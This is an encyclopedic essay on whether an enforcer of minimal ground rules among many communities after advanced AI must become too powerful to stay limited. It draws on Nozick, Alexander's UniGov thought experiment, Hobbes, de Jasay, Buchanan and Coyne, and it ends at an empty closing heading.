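# Whether enforcing minimal ground rules after advanced AI requires a power that cannot stay minimal

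## The argument that ground rules need a power too strong to limit

Several writers on the long-term future of AI favour an arrangement in which many communities live by their own customs under a few common ground rules. No community may conquer another, and anyone may leave. Each community decides everything else for itself, so one might hold all property in common while its neighbour runs on markets and a third builds its public life around a church.

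The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he called it a framework for utopia. The framework is laissez-faire, but the communities inside it need not be, and the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes his remark that the framework might contain no working capitalist institutions. Survey & Range's *The Archipelago* (2026) lists the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, the poet Édouard Glissant and the bloggers Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin among those who have since reinvented the scheme. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, reviewed writing from the AI alignment, effective altruist, rationalist and progress communities and judged Nozick's version arguably the closest thing they have to a consensus on a good society after artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most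 of the intellectual work people do). This is one reader's impression of a small circle of writers, though the idea does appear often in their work.

The rules need an enforcer, which is whatever body, group of bodies or machine makes the communities obey. Its mandate is the set of tasks it has authority to perform. Advocates usually want a narrow mandate, close to that of Nozick's minimal state (the older term is "night-watchman state"), which only protects people against violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. The worry is that an enforcer strong enough to police every community would be too strong for anyone to hold to such a mandate.

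### Archipelago and UniGov

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, worked out the details further than most in Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In his thought experiment, a wizard reveals a chain of unsettled islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Each colony writes a charter and picks its own form of government, anything from absolute monarchy to direct democracy. The wizard then puts the colonies under a united government, UniGov, and gives it a growing list of rules to enforce. UniGov must be able to see and do certain things to enforce each rule.

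The first ground rule is a ban on war. Every community contributes to a military whose only job is to crush invasions, so UniGov needs more force than the strongest island and more than any group of islands likely to attack together. How much it needs to monitor depends on the weapons. A fleet takes weeks to assemble in view of the neighbours, so UniGov can more or less wait for news of it. But if one laboratory can secretly build a weapon that does its damage in an hour, UniGov would have to inspect laboratories before any attack took place.

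The same military enforces two rules about harm that crosses borders. If one community's carbon emissions threaten the others, UniGov orders it to stop and uses force if it refuses. No community may broadcast media into an island that doesn't want it. Both rules require monitoring, and the emissions rule also requires a judgement about how much indirect harm is too much. Alexander opens his essay with how far people can stretch that sort of judgement, so it is a little surprising that UniGov makes it.

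Guaranteeing free exit requires more of UniGov. Anyone who wants to leave goes to a UniGov embassy and gets a free flight out, and if people at home obstruct her, threaten her family or apply even slight coercion, UniGov burns their city. The tone is jocular, but enforcing the rule would require a UniGov post within everyone's reach, some way of learning about threats made in private, and the means to punish any city on the islands. UniGov would also have to use discretion. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports an objection Kukathas made to Nozick, that a state which guarantees exit has to decide how easy exit should be. A free flight does little for someone who would lose her house, her trade and her friends by taking it. Alexander concedes that Americans already have broad legal rights to leave and hardly use them, because people are rooted where they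 live. An enforcer that took these obstacles seriously could end up regulating property and debts.

Children may not know that there is anywhere else to go. Alexander proposes strict UniGov laws on child-rearing and a compulsory class in which a UniGov representative tells every child about the other communities and how to reach them. To do this, UniGov needs to know where every child is, get a teacher onto every island, and tell a strict household from an abusive one. This duty reaches further into daily life than any of UniGov's others, but it follows fairly directly from the exit rule, since children can't use a right to leave if they have never heard of it.

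Alexander adds one more duty, a tax on people who benefit from a high-tax community's schools and then move away to avoid paying for them. He still calls UniGov the perfect night-watchman state, but it doesn't meet Nozick's definition, because a compulsory class and a compensating tax go beyond protection against force, theft and fraud. UniGov's list of duties grew while Alexander was still designing it, because some rules depended on further rules to work. An enforcer founded on the short list would later face the same pressure to add duties. That pressure can cause mandate creep, the growth of an enforcer's tasks or powers beyond those it was founded with, even without the ambitious officials usually associated with it.

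*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Alexander never explains who would serve in the military, who would control it or who would set the curriculum. The islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say, and nothing checks it. Other users fairly replied that the islands are a model for thinking about real choices, and Alexander himself doubts that the scheme is practical. But the difficult question is who restrains UniGov, and the story can leave it unanswered only because the wizard has no wish to rule and could smite anyone he liked.

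Alexander does recognise the problem when he discusses Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that people should accept a ruler strong enough to crush anybody who starts a fight. Alexander objects that this replaces the danger of war with the danger of tyranny.

### The five steps

Put generally, the argument runs as follows.

1. Ground rules bind only if someone can stop the strongest would-be violator.
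2. So the enforcer must be dominant, meaning stronger than any community or likely coalition of communities.
3. Those it polices cannot stop a dominant enforcer.
4. A power that nobody can stop will in time exceed its mandate.
5. So minimal rules cannot keep a minimal enforcer.

Step 1 is close to a truism. A ban on conquest that binds every island except the strongest does not protect the others from the island they have most reason to fear. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals, makes the same point about exit. If exit rights are to hold against any entity, some mechanism must be able to override that entity, and nobody can have a right to exit that mechanism, which the survey calls a "non-exitable enforcement layer". It considers the problem probably not fatal, because it holds that classical liberalism already handles it through the state.

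Step 2 brings in an assumption, that one enforcer does the stopping. Communities might defend themselves, or come to one another's aid.

Step 3 does not clearly follow from step 2. Let *e* be the enforcer's strength, *v* the strength of the strongest coalition that would form to break the rules, and *r* the strength of the strongest coalition that would form to resist the enforcer. Enforcement requires only that *e* > *v*, but step 3 requires that *e* > *r*, and *r* may be much larger than *v*. Few islands would join a war of conquest, but nearly all might join against a UniGov that had begun seizing islands for itself. Whenever *r* > *e* > *v*, the enforcer can enforce the rules and the communities can still stop it. The word "likely" in the definition of dominance makes this easy to miss, because a coalition against the enforcer may become likely only once the enforcer misbehaves. A defense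 of step 3 therefore has to explain why *r* would stay below *e*, for instance because the communities cannot coordinate in time or because the enforcer has disarmed them.

Step 4 is a prediction about conduct. Kukathas, as quoted by Natural Rights Libertarian, thinks the state "will never be merely a framework", since it has the force to tax and restructure society in its own interests. The blog replies that he is describing historical states, whereas Nozick was describing an ideal one. That may rescue Nozick's theory, but it does little to reassure anyone who has to build an enforcer.

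The prediction doesn't depend on greed, either. Suppose the enforcer has a 1% chance each year of overstepping in a way nobody can reverse. The chance that this happens at least once is about 63% over a century and about 95% over three centuries. Step 3 is what makes the overstepping irreversible, and so turns an ordinary abuse into lock-in, a situation that later people can't change. The figures are only an illustration, and they assume that the yearly risk stays constant. If the risk shrinks fast enough as the institution matures, or if someone can build an enforcer that carries no such risk, the total need not come near certainty.

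### Mandate, capacity and use

The word "minimal" in step 5 is ambiguous. It can describe the enforcer's mandate (what it is allowed to do), its capacity (what it is able to do, whether or not it is allowed), or how much it uses that capacity in practice. An enforcer can be minimal in one sense but not in another. For example, the crew of a nuclear-missile submarine has a narrow mandate and the capacity to destroy many cities, and no such crew has ever fired its missiles in war.

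Steps 1 and 2 concern only the enforcer's capacity. If they work, they show that it cannot be small, however short the list of rules is. If UniGov enforced only the ban on conquest, it would no longer need the teachers and the embassies, but it would still have to be able to beat the strongest island. If step 5 means only this, most defenders of the settlement can accept it, because they always expected the enforcer to hold a large reserve of unused force. When Alexander writes that UniGov does very little, he is describing how much it uses its power.

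The conclusion worth fighting over is that use will outgrow the mandate, or that the enforcer will get the mandate rewritten to cover whatever it has started doing. That conclusion needs steps 3 and 4 as well, and the main positions divide over which step to give up:

- James Madison, one of the framers of the United States Constitution, rejects step 3, because communities can stop an enforcer whose powers are divided and which they remain strong enough to resist.
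- The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects step 4: Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, allows for a minimal singleton (a singleton being a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level) in the form of a machine enforcer with no drive to expand.
- The polycentric view rejects step 2 and relies on several independent centres of power with none supreme, much as Kukathas (2003), in *The Liberal Archipelago*, describes a free society of competing and overlapping jurisdictions.
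- The sceptics accept all five steps.
- Nozick shows what a dominant protective agency, bound by individual rights, may rightly do, and leaves step 4 unanswered.

### What advanced AI changes

AI may make violations more dangerous, which raises *v* and therefore the capacity required in step 2. The extreme case is a community that controls a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* warns that the capability gap between enforcers and violators may then be enormous, and that whoever controls such a system might find it trivial to prevent people from leaving.

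The enforcer could also end up with more to police. Ramsahoye worries about cultures that spread by AI-designed persuasion, and argues that they can be contained only where defences against such persuasion reliably beat the attack. Otherwise, he argues, the other communities would have to exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them, which goes far beyond a night watchman's job. Communities might also manufacture digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go. To keep the exit rule meaningful, the enforcer would then have to control what kinds of mind anyone may create, a much greater intrusion than Alexander's compulsory class.

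At the same time, AI may allow enforcement with fewer people, since software could do much of the work of embassies, inspectors and teachers on every island. Bostrom names better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI among the technologies that might help a singleton to form, and he thinks a singleton might remain stable forever if such tools let it prevent internal challenges. An enforcer that needs fewer people could be one that the public hardly notices from day to day. It could also be one that no longer depends on soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order, which would remove one of the older limits on power and lower *r*.

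Much then depends on whether attack or defence gains more from the new technology. People who expect attack to win may reluctantly prefer a singleton, as *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes, and people who expect defence to win find a world of many powers more attractive. Strong defences would let communities protect themselves, so the ban on conquest would need a much weaker enforcer. But strong defences would not help secure free exit, and might well make it harder to secure. Ramsahoye describes a future in which every community has sealed itself off so well that its own members cannot get out. To free them, an enforcer would have to be able to break through defences that no other community could.

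## Nozick's dominant protective agency, bound by individual rights

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argued against individualist anarchists, who wanted no enforcer at all. They hold that every state wrongs people by punishing anyone else who enforces justice and by making some people pay for the protection of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, an encounter with the economist Murray Rothbard, the main champion of this view in the later twentieth century, prompted Nozick to work on a defence of the minimal state. He describes how a state could grow out of anarchy without anyone violating anyone else's rights. The resulting enforcer is stronger than anybody else in its territory, so Nozick accepts something close to the first two of the five steps, but he adds moral limits on what that enforcer may do.

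### Rights as limits on action

Nozick starts from what the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke called the state of nature, where there is no government but people already have rights to their lives, liberty and possessions. Each person may defend those rights, demand compensation from wrongdoers and punish them.

Nozick treats these rights as "side constraints", meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. One could instead treat respect for rights as a goal and try to minimize the total number of violations. The difference matters when a mob is burning its way through a town and would stop if somebody punished an innocent man for the crime that enraged it. Punishing him may be right if the goal is to minimize violations, but nobody may do it if rights are side constraints, however many people the mob will hurt.

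Nozick's reason is that people are separate. Someone who puts up with the dentist benefits from it herself later, but a person whom others sacrifice for the general good gets nothing in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes this argument as too easy, because it attributes to the utilitarian a belief in a social entity with a good of its own, when the utilitarian could hold only that it is rational to reduce burdens, whoever bears them. Nozick also admits that he has no precise theory of what rights are based on.

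Side constraints would give an enforcer a much tighter mandate than the goal of minimising rights violations would, because the enforcer could not defend mass searches or detention by pointing to the violations they prevent. But in a footnote, Nozick says he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether people may break the constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". An enforcer that polices very dangerous weapons could hardly avoid the question, and an exception for catastrophes is an obvious place for mandate creep to begin.

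### From protection firms to a minimal state

People in the state of nature judge their own cases too generously and punish too harshly, so feuds have no clear end. A weak person may be unable to enforce her rights at all. Nozick first considers a mutual-protection group whose members all answer one another's calls. But then everyone is always on call, and a paranoid or quarrelsome member can drag the rest into his fights. So people hire others to do the work, and firms begin to sell protection policies at different prices. Such a firm acts as its clients' agent and has only the rights they hand over to it. If no client could rightly do something, the firm can't either, however many clients it has.

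Sooner or later clients of different firms quarrel, and their firms disagree about who is in the right. Nozick thinks only three outcomes are worth considering:

- One firm keeps winning the fights, and the loser's clients move to the winner.
- Each firm wins near its own headquarters, and people move house or change firms until each firm has its own territory.
- The firms fight evenly, or see that they would, and agree on a court to settle their disputes. Nozick counts the result as "one unified federal judicial system".

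In each case nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system, because the value of protection depends on how strong other people's protection is. A weaker firm may fail to protect its client against a stronger one, so clients gradually move to the strongest firm and the others decline. The firm or federation that prevails is the dominant protective agency. Nozick calls this an invisible-hand explanation because nobody set out to create the agency.

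At this stage little restrains the agency except its own good faith, which Nozick assumes. He considers an "outlaw" agency that attacks people. Other agencies might unite against it, or people might boycott its clients, though he thinks a boycott would look effective only on very optimistic assumptions. He also observes that an open plunderer would have a harder time than a state, since citizens who believe a state is legitimate willingly pay its taxes and fight its battles. This suggests that the more legitimate a dominant enforcer looks, the fewer people are likely to resist when it oversteps.

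The agency still shares its territory with a few independents, who have bought no protection and enforce their own rights. One of them might punish a client of the agency on flimsy evidence. Nozick argues that nobody may punish a person without first establishing guilt by the best feasible means. Using an unreliable procedure is wrong even when it gives the right result, just as playing Russian roulette on someone is wrong even when the gun doesn't fire. Anyone may resist such a procedure, so the agency may resist it for its clients and punish the people who use it. The agency claims no right that the independents lack, but only it is strong enough to act on its own judgement every time, and this gives it a de facto monopoly.

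The ban applies only to procedures used on the agency's clients, so the agency may not interfere when two independents settle a quarrel between themselves. The ban is also limited to procedures that are unreliable or unfair, or that have not been shown to be reliable and fair. This second limit is weaker than it sounds, because the agency decides which procedures those are. Nozick expects a "strong tendency" for it to find fault with all procedures but its own, and he says that its power makes it "the arbiter of correctness".

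Nozick calls an agency with this monopoly that protects only paying customers an ultraminimal state. It puts the independents at a disadvantage, because they can no longer credibly threaten a client who wrongs them. Under his principle of compensation, people who ban a risky activity for their own safety must make up the disadvantage to those who might have done it harmlessly. If they forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, for example, they owe him the difference between the cost of taxis and what he would have spent on running a car. The cheapest way to compensate the independents is to protect them against the agency's own clients, at a reduced fee for those who cannot afford the full one. The agency then protects nearly everyone in its territory and has become a minimal state. Some people do pay for the protection of others, but as compensation for a ban that benefits them.

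This last step assumes that people generally do what morality requires. Nozick acknowledges the assumption and concedes that the people running an ultraminimal state might refuse to compensate anyone. He says he would feel more confident with an explanation that also gave them an incentive to do it. The derivation therefore relies on the agency to compensate people voluntarily when its power over them is greatest. That is acceptable in an argument about what a state may do, but it would be a serious gap in a plan to build one.

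### Rivals, and the fear of a Frankenstein monster

A dominant agency has an interest in staying dominant, but Nozick argues that self-defence does not entitle it to forbid people to join a competitor, or to limit how much power others acquire so that they can never outmatch it together. It may act against a danger that comes from something the other party has already done, but not against one that depends on a further decision to do wrong. Suppose a country spins a roulette wheel with a 2.5% chance of inflicting war on its neighbour. The neighbour may attack to stop it, but may not attack a country that is merely arming, even if there is the same 2.5% chance that the country will later decide to attack.

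This matters for step 3 because an enforcer could make itself unstoppable by disarming everyone else. Nozick's rule forbids that, so if an agency obeyed the rule, its clients and neighbours might still be able to stop it together.

Nozick recognises that people who hold back under this rule may be weaker when the wrong comes, but he thinks it reasonable to ask this of them. Asking it is harder to justify if weapons can do their damage within an hour, because an enforcer that had to wait for a decision to attack might be too late to prevent a conquest.

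Nozick also comes very close to stating step 4. He imagines anarchists who foresee the process that leads to a state and have historical and theoretical grounds to fear that the state is a "Frankenstein monster" that will not stay limited to minimal functions. They might all decline to buy protection so that no state ever arises. He replies that they would probably fail, because each of them does better by joining an agency whatever the others do.

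He illustrates the incentives with a table of payoffs for two people. If both join an agency, each gets 5. If only one joins, that person gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither joins, each gets *x*. As long as *x* is below 10, each does better by joining, whatever the other does. But if *x* is also above 5, both would be better off if neither joined. The state, which many writers propose as the solution to prisoner's dilemmas, is then the result of one. The reply addresses whether the anarchists could prevent the state, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to fear it. A sceptic could read the table as explaining how people come to be ruled by an enforcer they all had good reason to avoid.

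### The framework for utopia and its central authority

The last chapter of the book gives a separate argument for the minimal state. Its framework for utopia lets anyone found a community, including one much stricter than the state around it. Members who jointly own their land can set conditions for living there, such as requiring every resident to give a share of income to the poor, which Nozick would not allow a state to require.

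Like Alexander, Nozick sees that a right to leave is less useful to people who have settled in a community, and he worries about those whose community has changed since they joined. He suggests that people who join can insist on a contract that compensates them if the community departs from an agreed structure, and can use the money to move. An enforcer would only have to enforce the contract, which is much less than regulating each community's internal life. But this helps only people who were able to bargain when they joined, which excludes children born into a community.

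Nozick discusses the central authority in a subsection called "Utopian Means and Ends". After criticising utopian writers for ignoring obvious problems, he lists some that his own framework leaves open, including how people will select a central authority and how they will ensure that it "does, and does only, what it is supposed to do". The authority's main job would be to keep the framework working, for instance by preventing communities from invading others and seizing their people or assets. It would also settle conflicts that communities cannot resolve peacefully. Nozick declines to investigate what form it should take, saying only that the form should stay open to improvement in its details.

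Nozick calls the problems of controlling an authority strong enough for its job "difficult and important", but says he ignores them because he has "nothing special to add to the standard literature" on federations, confederations, decentralisation, and checks and balances. In effect, he leaves step 4 to writers such as Madison. That is reasonable for a philosopher whose subject is rights, but people who cite his framework as a model for the long-term future are citing a design from which he deliberately omitted these controls.

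Nozick does say more about exit. The authority would have to enforce each person's right to leave, even though someone who wants to go may owe the community for an education, have family obligations there, or be escaping punishment. Someone also has to decide what she can take with her. Children must learn what alternatives exist, even if their community would rather they didn't hear of a place a hundred miles away with great sexual freedom. Nozick had noticed the duties that enlarged UniGov forty years before Alexander. He still calls the framework equivalent to the minimal state, but a duty to inform children fits that description no better in his scheme than in Alexander's.

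Near the end of the chapter, Nozick adds that people's conclusions about controls will shape the internal structure of the protective agencies they choose to join. Customers could thus demand safeguards as part of the service. They would have the most influence early on, while several agencies compete. Once one agency is dominant, by his own account of the market, a customer who dislikes its safeguards has no equally safe alternative.

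### The anarchists' objections

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nozick never responded to the large critical literature on *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, so replies on his behalf must come mostly from the book itself. Rothbard's attack, a chapter of his *The Ethics of Liberty*, appears online as Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. Rothbard first argues that every state whose origins we know began in violence and conquest, and that there is no evidence that any grew out of protection firms. In his view, even a state that shrank to minimal size would still have the wrong origin. He concludes that Nozick should join the anarchists in calling for the abolition of all existing states, and then wait to see whether the invisible hand produces a new one.

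Nozick's stated aim was to refute the claim that states are immoral by their very nature, and a possible history is enough for that. The reply achieves this aim, but it does not justify any actual state. It also would not justify a future enforcer that gained dominance by conquest or, like UniGov, received it from a wizard.

Rothbard charges next that the dominant agency violates the rights of its rivals and their customers when it suppresses them. He asks what right it has to outlaw arbitration among the independents' own clients. This objection seems misdirected, since Nozick denies that the agency has any such right. Rothbard has a stronger objection when he asks why the independents may not ban the agency's risky procedures in turn. Nozick answers that they have the same right to do so but lack the power. That answer keeps the theory consistent but does little for an independent whom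 the agency has wrongly overruled.

Rothbard also relies on the libertarian writer Roy Childs, who pointed out that banning rival procedures is a deliberate decision and so can't be attributed to an invisible hand. Childs asked of the resulting monopoly, "What is to check its power?" It would be the only judge of disputes about its own functions, and without competitors it would have little reason to keep paying for careful procedures. This is the anarchist objection most relevant to mandate creep, and Nozick's only answer to it is the agency's duty to behave properly.

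Rothbard argues that once a state may forbid risky conduct, nothing stops it from growing into a total state. It could prohibit alcohol because drinkers commit more crimes, and compensate them with free grape juice, or it could lock up every member of a high-crime group. Nozick's rule about further wrong decisions seems to set a limit, since most people in such a group have not decided to commit a crime. But Rothbard cites Nozick's own suggestion of "resort detention centers" as compensation for people detained in advance, which raises doubt about how firmly Nozick held to the rule.

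Childs's 1977 essay, *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back*, argues that steps as permissible as those that led to the minimal state can also undo it. Suppose a new firm copies the state's procedures and lets the state monitor it. The state cannot call the firm's procedures too risky without condemning its own. The firm can charge less because it has no independents to compensate and no rivals to monitor. Under this pressure, the state stops paying compensation, which makes it an ultraminimal state again, and then loses customers until it is one firm among many.

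A defender can answer that the dominant agency still offers something a cheaper firm cannot match while it is weaker. As Nozick notes, only the dominant agency can guarantee its customers that nobody will use a procedure on them that it disapproves of. If the two firms instead agree on a common court, he would count them as a federation, and so as a state. Rothbard and Childs reject that classification, and whether rival agencies could last as an order of their own is a question for the polycentric view. Which firm wins customers probably depends on whether they care more about price or strength. Childs also assumes that an agency losing customers will let them go, although it has the means and a strong motive to stop them.

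David Gordon, a philosopher at the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the cascade towards dominance stops at an arbitrary point. Nothing in the mechanism obviously halts it at one agency per territory. If protection is worth more when the protector is stronger, that holds across borders too. The best answer in Nozick's book is that an agency's strength fades with distance from its base, so several agencies can each hold their own territory.

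But this answer is a problem for anyone who wants ground rules among all communities. Nozick says that the border between two such agencies would see about as much conflict as a border between states, so nobody would enforce a ban on conquest across it. If the cascade instead continues until a single agency covers the world, that agency can enforce the ban, but no outside power is left to restrain the agency.

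### When dominance is legitimate

To answer whether the dominant agency rules legitimately, Nozick compares it to a restaurant. By eating at a restaurant, you authorise it to serve and bill you, but it has no claim on your custom, and you wrong nobody by going elsewhere. Similarly, the agency is entitled to use the powers its clients have given it, but it is not entitled to be dominant. It can claim a greater entitlement than a small firm only because more people have authorised it to act for them. Anyone who violates a person's rights while working for the agency is as liable to punishment as a private citizen.

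The theory therefore sets fairly precise conditions for a dominant enforcer to be legitimate. It must have gained its position without violating rights, use only powers that its clients could have exercised themselves, compensate the people its bans disadvantage, and leave everyone free to build a rival. These conditions also provide a usable test for mandate creep: the agency exceeds its mandate as soon as it does something that no client could rightly have done alone. An agency that failed the test would lose its claim to legitimacy but keep its police and courts, so whether it stayed minimal would depend on who could make it stop. Nozick offers a possible alliance of other agencies, a boycott that he himself doubts, and a reference to the literature on checks and balances.

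## The sceptical view that so strong an enforcer outgrows its mandate

Nozick left open who could stop an agency that overstepped its mandate. Thomas Hobbes had argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nobody could, and that people should not try to give anyone that power.

### Hobbes's regress

In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers the complaint that the sovereign (the person or assembly with final authority) has too much power. Anyone who wants to reduce that power, he says, must submit to a greater power that can limit it. He extends the argument in chapter 29. If the law binds the sovereign, somebody must judge whether the sovereign has broken it and be able to punish the sovereign. That judge is then the real sovereign and needs a judge in turn, and so on without end.

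Suppose the islanders in Alexander's story grow nervous about UniGov and set up an inspectorate to control it. UniGov can ignore an inspectorate with a smaller fleet than its own, but one with a larger fleet can do everything to the islands that the islanders feared from UniGov.

The regress is a good argument for step 3 if the restraint has to come from one standing body. It is weaker against a coalition of communities that forms only when the enforcer misbehaves, because such a coalition rules nobody the rest of the time. Hobbes would probably have opposed this idea, because he blamed every great misfortune of a commonwealth on its subjects' disobedience. He also wanted a sovereign to prevent the kind of war that a league of islands would fight against UniGov.

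The economist Anthony de Jasay restated the regress in terms of contracts in *Against Politics* (1997). People who cannot trust one another to keep their agreements hire an enforcer. But their agreement with the enforcer also needs an enforcer, and so on. De Jasay complains that theorists usually avoid the problem by treating the enforcer as a "programmed automaton" that makes no choices of its own. He expects a real enforcer to enforce the rules only when it gains more by doing so.

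Even if all this is right, it shows only that nobody can stop the enforcer. Step 4 predicts that the enforcer will go too far, so the sceptics also need to explain what would push it to do so. They have offered at least four explanations.

### The enforcer as its own judge

An enforcer that settles disputes about its own mandate is likely to settle them in its own favour. Locke made this objection to absolute monarchy. He thought people would be better off in the state of nature, despite its inconveniences, than under a ruler who judges his own case. The philosopher Eric Mack recalls this passage in an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He observes that Nozick's agency is a business with customers, managers and shareholders, and that it has no constitution or division of powers to check its judgement. Brutus, a pamphleteer who opposed the proposed United States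 Constitution, had a similar worry about the Supreme Court it would create.

In the lead essay of a 2008 debate in Cato Unbound, an online libertarian journal, de Jasay gives the example of a king who breaks a rule about what kings may do. The king controls the armed force, so he would have to enforce the rule against himself. De Jasay argues that a constitution, like a chastity belt whose wearer can reach the key, can only cause delay. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had defended constitutional clauses that govern their own amendment as logically sound. De Jasay doesn't dispute the logic, but his objection is about who holds the weapons. He doubts that dividing a government into legislature, executive and courts would help, because this separates the government's functions without dividing its armed force.

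An enforcer can also loosen its limits without openly breaking them. Article 14 of Germany's constitution guarantees property, and a presiding judge on the Constitutional Court read it as capping taxation at half of anyone's resources. The court's other chamber disagreed, and de Jasay reports that by 2008 the debate seemed to be fading. So the limit on what the German state could take depended on how the state's own judges read one clause. Still, one of those judges did try to impose a limit, which the king in de Jasay's example would not do.

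### Coalitions that want the enforcer's powers

De Jasay's best-known argument, in "Is Limited Government Possible?" (1989, reprinted in *Against Politics*), does not assume a self-interested ruler. He supposes that government is a perfect instrument of society with no will of its own, and argues that its limits would still fail because some members of society would gain by removing them.

A constitution might forbid taking one person's property to give it to others, but allow amendments unless at least two people object. Peter and Paul, the two richest, can together block any amendment. But the others can win Paul's support for an amendment to take Peter's property by letting him keep his own and giving him a share. If there are a hundred people and Peter owns 990 coins, each of the other 99 gains 10. Further amendments can then lower the number of votes needed, since a smaller coalition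 has more people to take from and fewer to share with. De Jasay thinks this stops only when a bare majority can decide anything. In an interview quoted by Liberty Fund (2015), he concludes from much the same example that "in this valley of tears there is no limited government".

If the members are communities, the coalition wants the enforcer's services. Most of the islands might like UniGov to suppress a religion they find offensive, or to tax a rich port, and they could win the votes they lack by promising exemptions. Even an enforcer that never widened its mandate would have some favours to hand out. The economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue in *Cronyism* that any state, even a minimal one, involves some cronyism.

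The story is weakest in explaining why Paul would accept the deal. De Jasay admits that a far-sighted Paul would refuse, because he is the obvious next victim once the constitution has changed. He answers that the rich have usually been willing to join alliances against the very rich. That may be true, but it is a claim about history and no longer a deduction from self-interest. It is also hard to reconcile with another chapter of the same book, where he argues that people can keep contracts without a state because they look ahead to later dealings. If foresight can sustain contracts, it might sustain a constitution too. Perhaps the cases differ because a cheated trader can retaliate next time, whereas Peter can do little to a coalition that controls the government.

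### From protection to other work

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan distinguished a protective state from a productive state. Econlib's *Lessons and Challenges in The Limits of Liberty* describes the contract he imagined people negotiating. They promise to stop preying on one another, define their rights, and set the limits of a protective state that will enforce the contract. They also agree on how to make collective decisions about a productive state, which supplies other public goods they may want. According to Liberty Fund (2013), Buchanan thought both kinds of state had a proper role and rejected anarchy for broadly Hobbesian reasons.

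His distinction helps explain what can go wrong when one body does both jobs. A protective state works like a referee, who decides whether somebody has broken a rule and has no stake in the score. A productive state chooses projects, spends money and divides up the costs, so it has a stake in the outcome. UniGov takes on this second role when it begins to tax people who leave the islands that educated them. If an emigrant refuses to pay, the body that set the tax and wants the money also judges the dispute. Each further service would bring more disputes of this kind, and people would steadily demand more services. De Jasay attributes this demand to funding through general taxation. Using a little more seems free to each person, and nobody has an equally strong reason to ask for less.

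The obvious remedy is to forbid the enforcer to do anything except protect people. Coyne doubts that this would be enough. In *The Protective State* (2018), he names five channels through which protection itself can threaten liberty:

- officials interpret open-ended rules;
- institutions change while staying within their formal constraints;
- power becomes more centralised;
- people acquire skills that make coercion easier;
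- the state acquires equipment that makes coercion easier.

An enforcer could outgrow its mandate without bad motives. To find secret weapons, it needs sensors, records and trained analysts, and the same people and equipment could find dissidents. An essay from the Hoover Institution makes a related point against libertarians who want a high-capacity state for a few good purposes. Such a state's latent power, it argues, is easier to use for other purposes than a weak state's.

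*Police State, U.S.A.*, a paper Coyne co-wrote, gives examples from the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government expanded its police powers to protect citizens, and many of the new measures remain, including surveillance programmes, the militarisation of the police and the no-fly list. Economists call this one-way growth in a crisis a ratchet effect.

Coyne's argument is probably the most troublesome of the four for anyone designing an enforcer. A founder could make the mandate harder to amend, or leave public services to the communities, but could not remove the means of coercion, because the enforcer needs them to enforce anything. The Mercatus Center, which published the essay, infers that constitutional limits might only postpone the erosion of liberal societies. Coyne is more cautious, claiming only that protection may have these effects, whereas according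 to step 4 it eventually will.

### Whether the growth is inevitable

Two participants in Cato Unbound's 2008 debate *Is Limited Government Possible?* thought de Jasay's conclusion was too strong. One of them, the legal scholar Randy Barnett, wrote that the United States government has lost many of its original constraints but still obeys some, and that Congress and the states have not even tried to use all the power the Supreme Court would probably allow them. De Jasay could reply, as he wrote in his lead essay, that governments may observe limits on things they have no strong wish to do. But if every limit that holds is taken as one the government didn't mind, it is hard to say what evidence would count against him.

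The political scientist Michael Munger argued in *Can an Omnipotent Government Make a Rock Bigger Than It Can Lift?* (2008) that even a selfish ruler can gain from real limits. If nobody can hold a king to his promises, lenders demand ruinous interest or hide their wealth, and investment shrinks. In his rejoinder, de Jasay granted that restraint sometimes benefits a ruler, but asked whether any set of rules could stop a government from doing what it wants. The distinction is fair, but Munger still gives a reason why a power that nobody can stop might keep to its limits, though that reason applies only while the ruler needs lenders.

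De Jasay himself gives a different kind of exception, the Habsburg monarchy. He calls it, for much of its history, a "lazy tyranny" that left its subjects alone because it could serve the dynasty's interests with little effort. So whether an unstoppable enforcer oversteps depends partly on what it wants. At the end of the 1989 essay, he suggests that limits last only where people refuse certain uses of power by reflex, without calculating the benefits. His example is an old story in which the people of Medina, afraid that speculators would corner the millet, asked the Prophet Mohammed to fix its price, and he replied indignantly that only Allah could do that.

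### Kukathas on the interests of the state

Kukathas expects any state to pursue interests of its own, and he applies the sceptical argument to Nozick's framework. According to Natural Rights Libertarian, he thinks the state would eventually offer people its own way of life, alongside those the communities offer. Even the taxes for a minimal state might make it impossible for communities that produce no significant surplus to survive. A monastery that grows only what it eats, for example, would have to start producing for sale or close.

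Mark Friedman, who writes the blog, distinguishes Nozick's ideal state from historical ones. He also replies that if decent people would move from anarchy to a minimal state through voluntary trades, as Nozick claims, nobody could force them back without violating their rights. He adds that he knows of no territory where an orderly anarchy that respects rights now exists. Mack notes that Nozick's minimal state taxes no one and is funded by selling protection, which is a further answer to the objection about taxes. The monastery would still have to pay the fee or rely on whatever discount the agency offered.

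### What the sceptics would do instead

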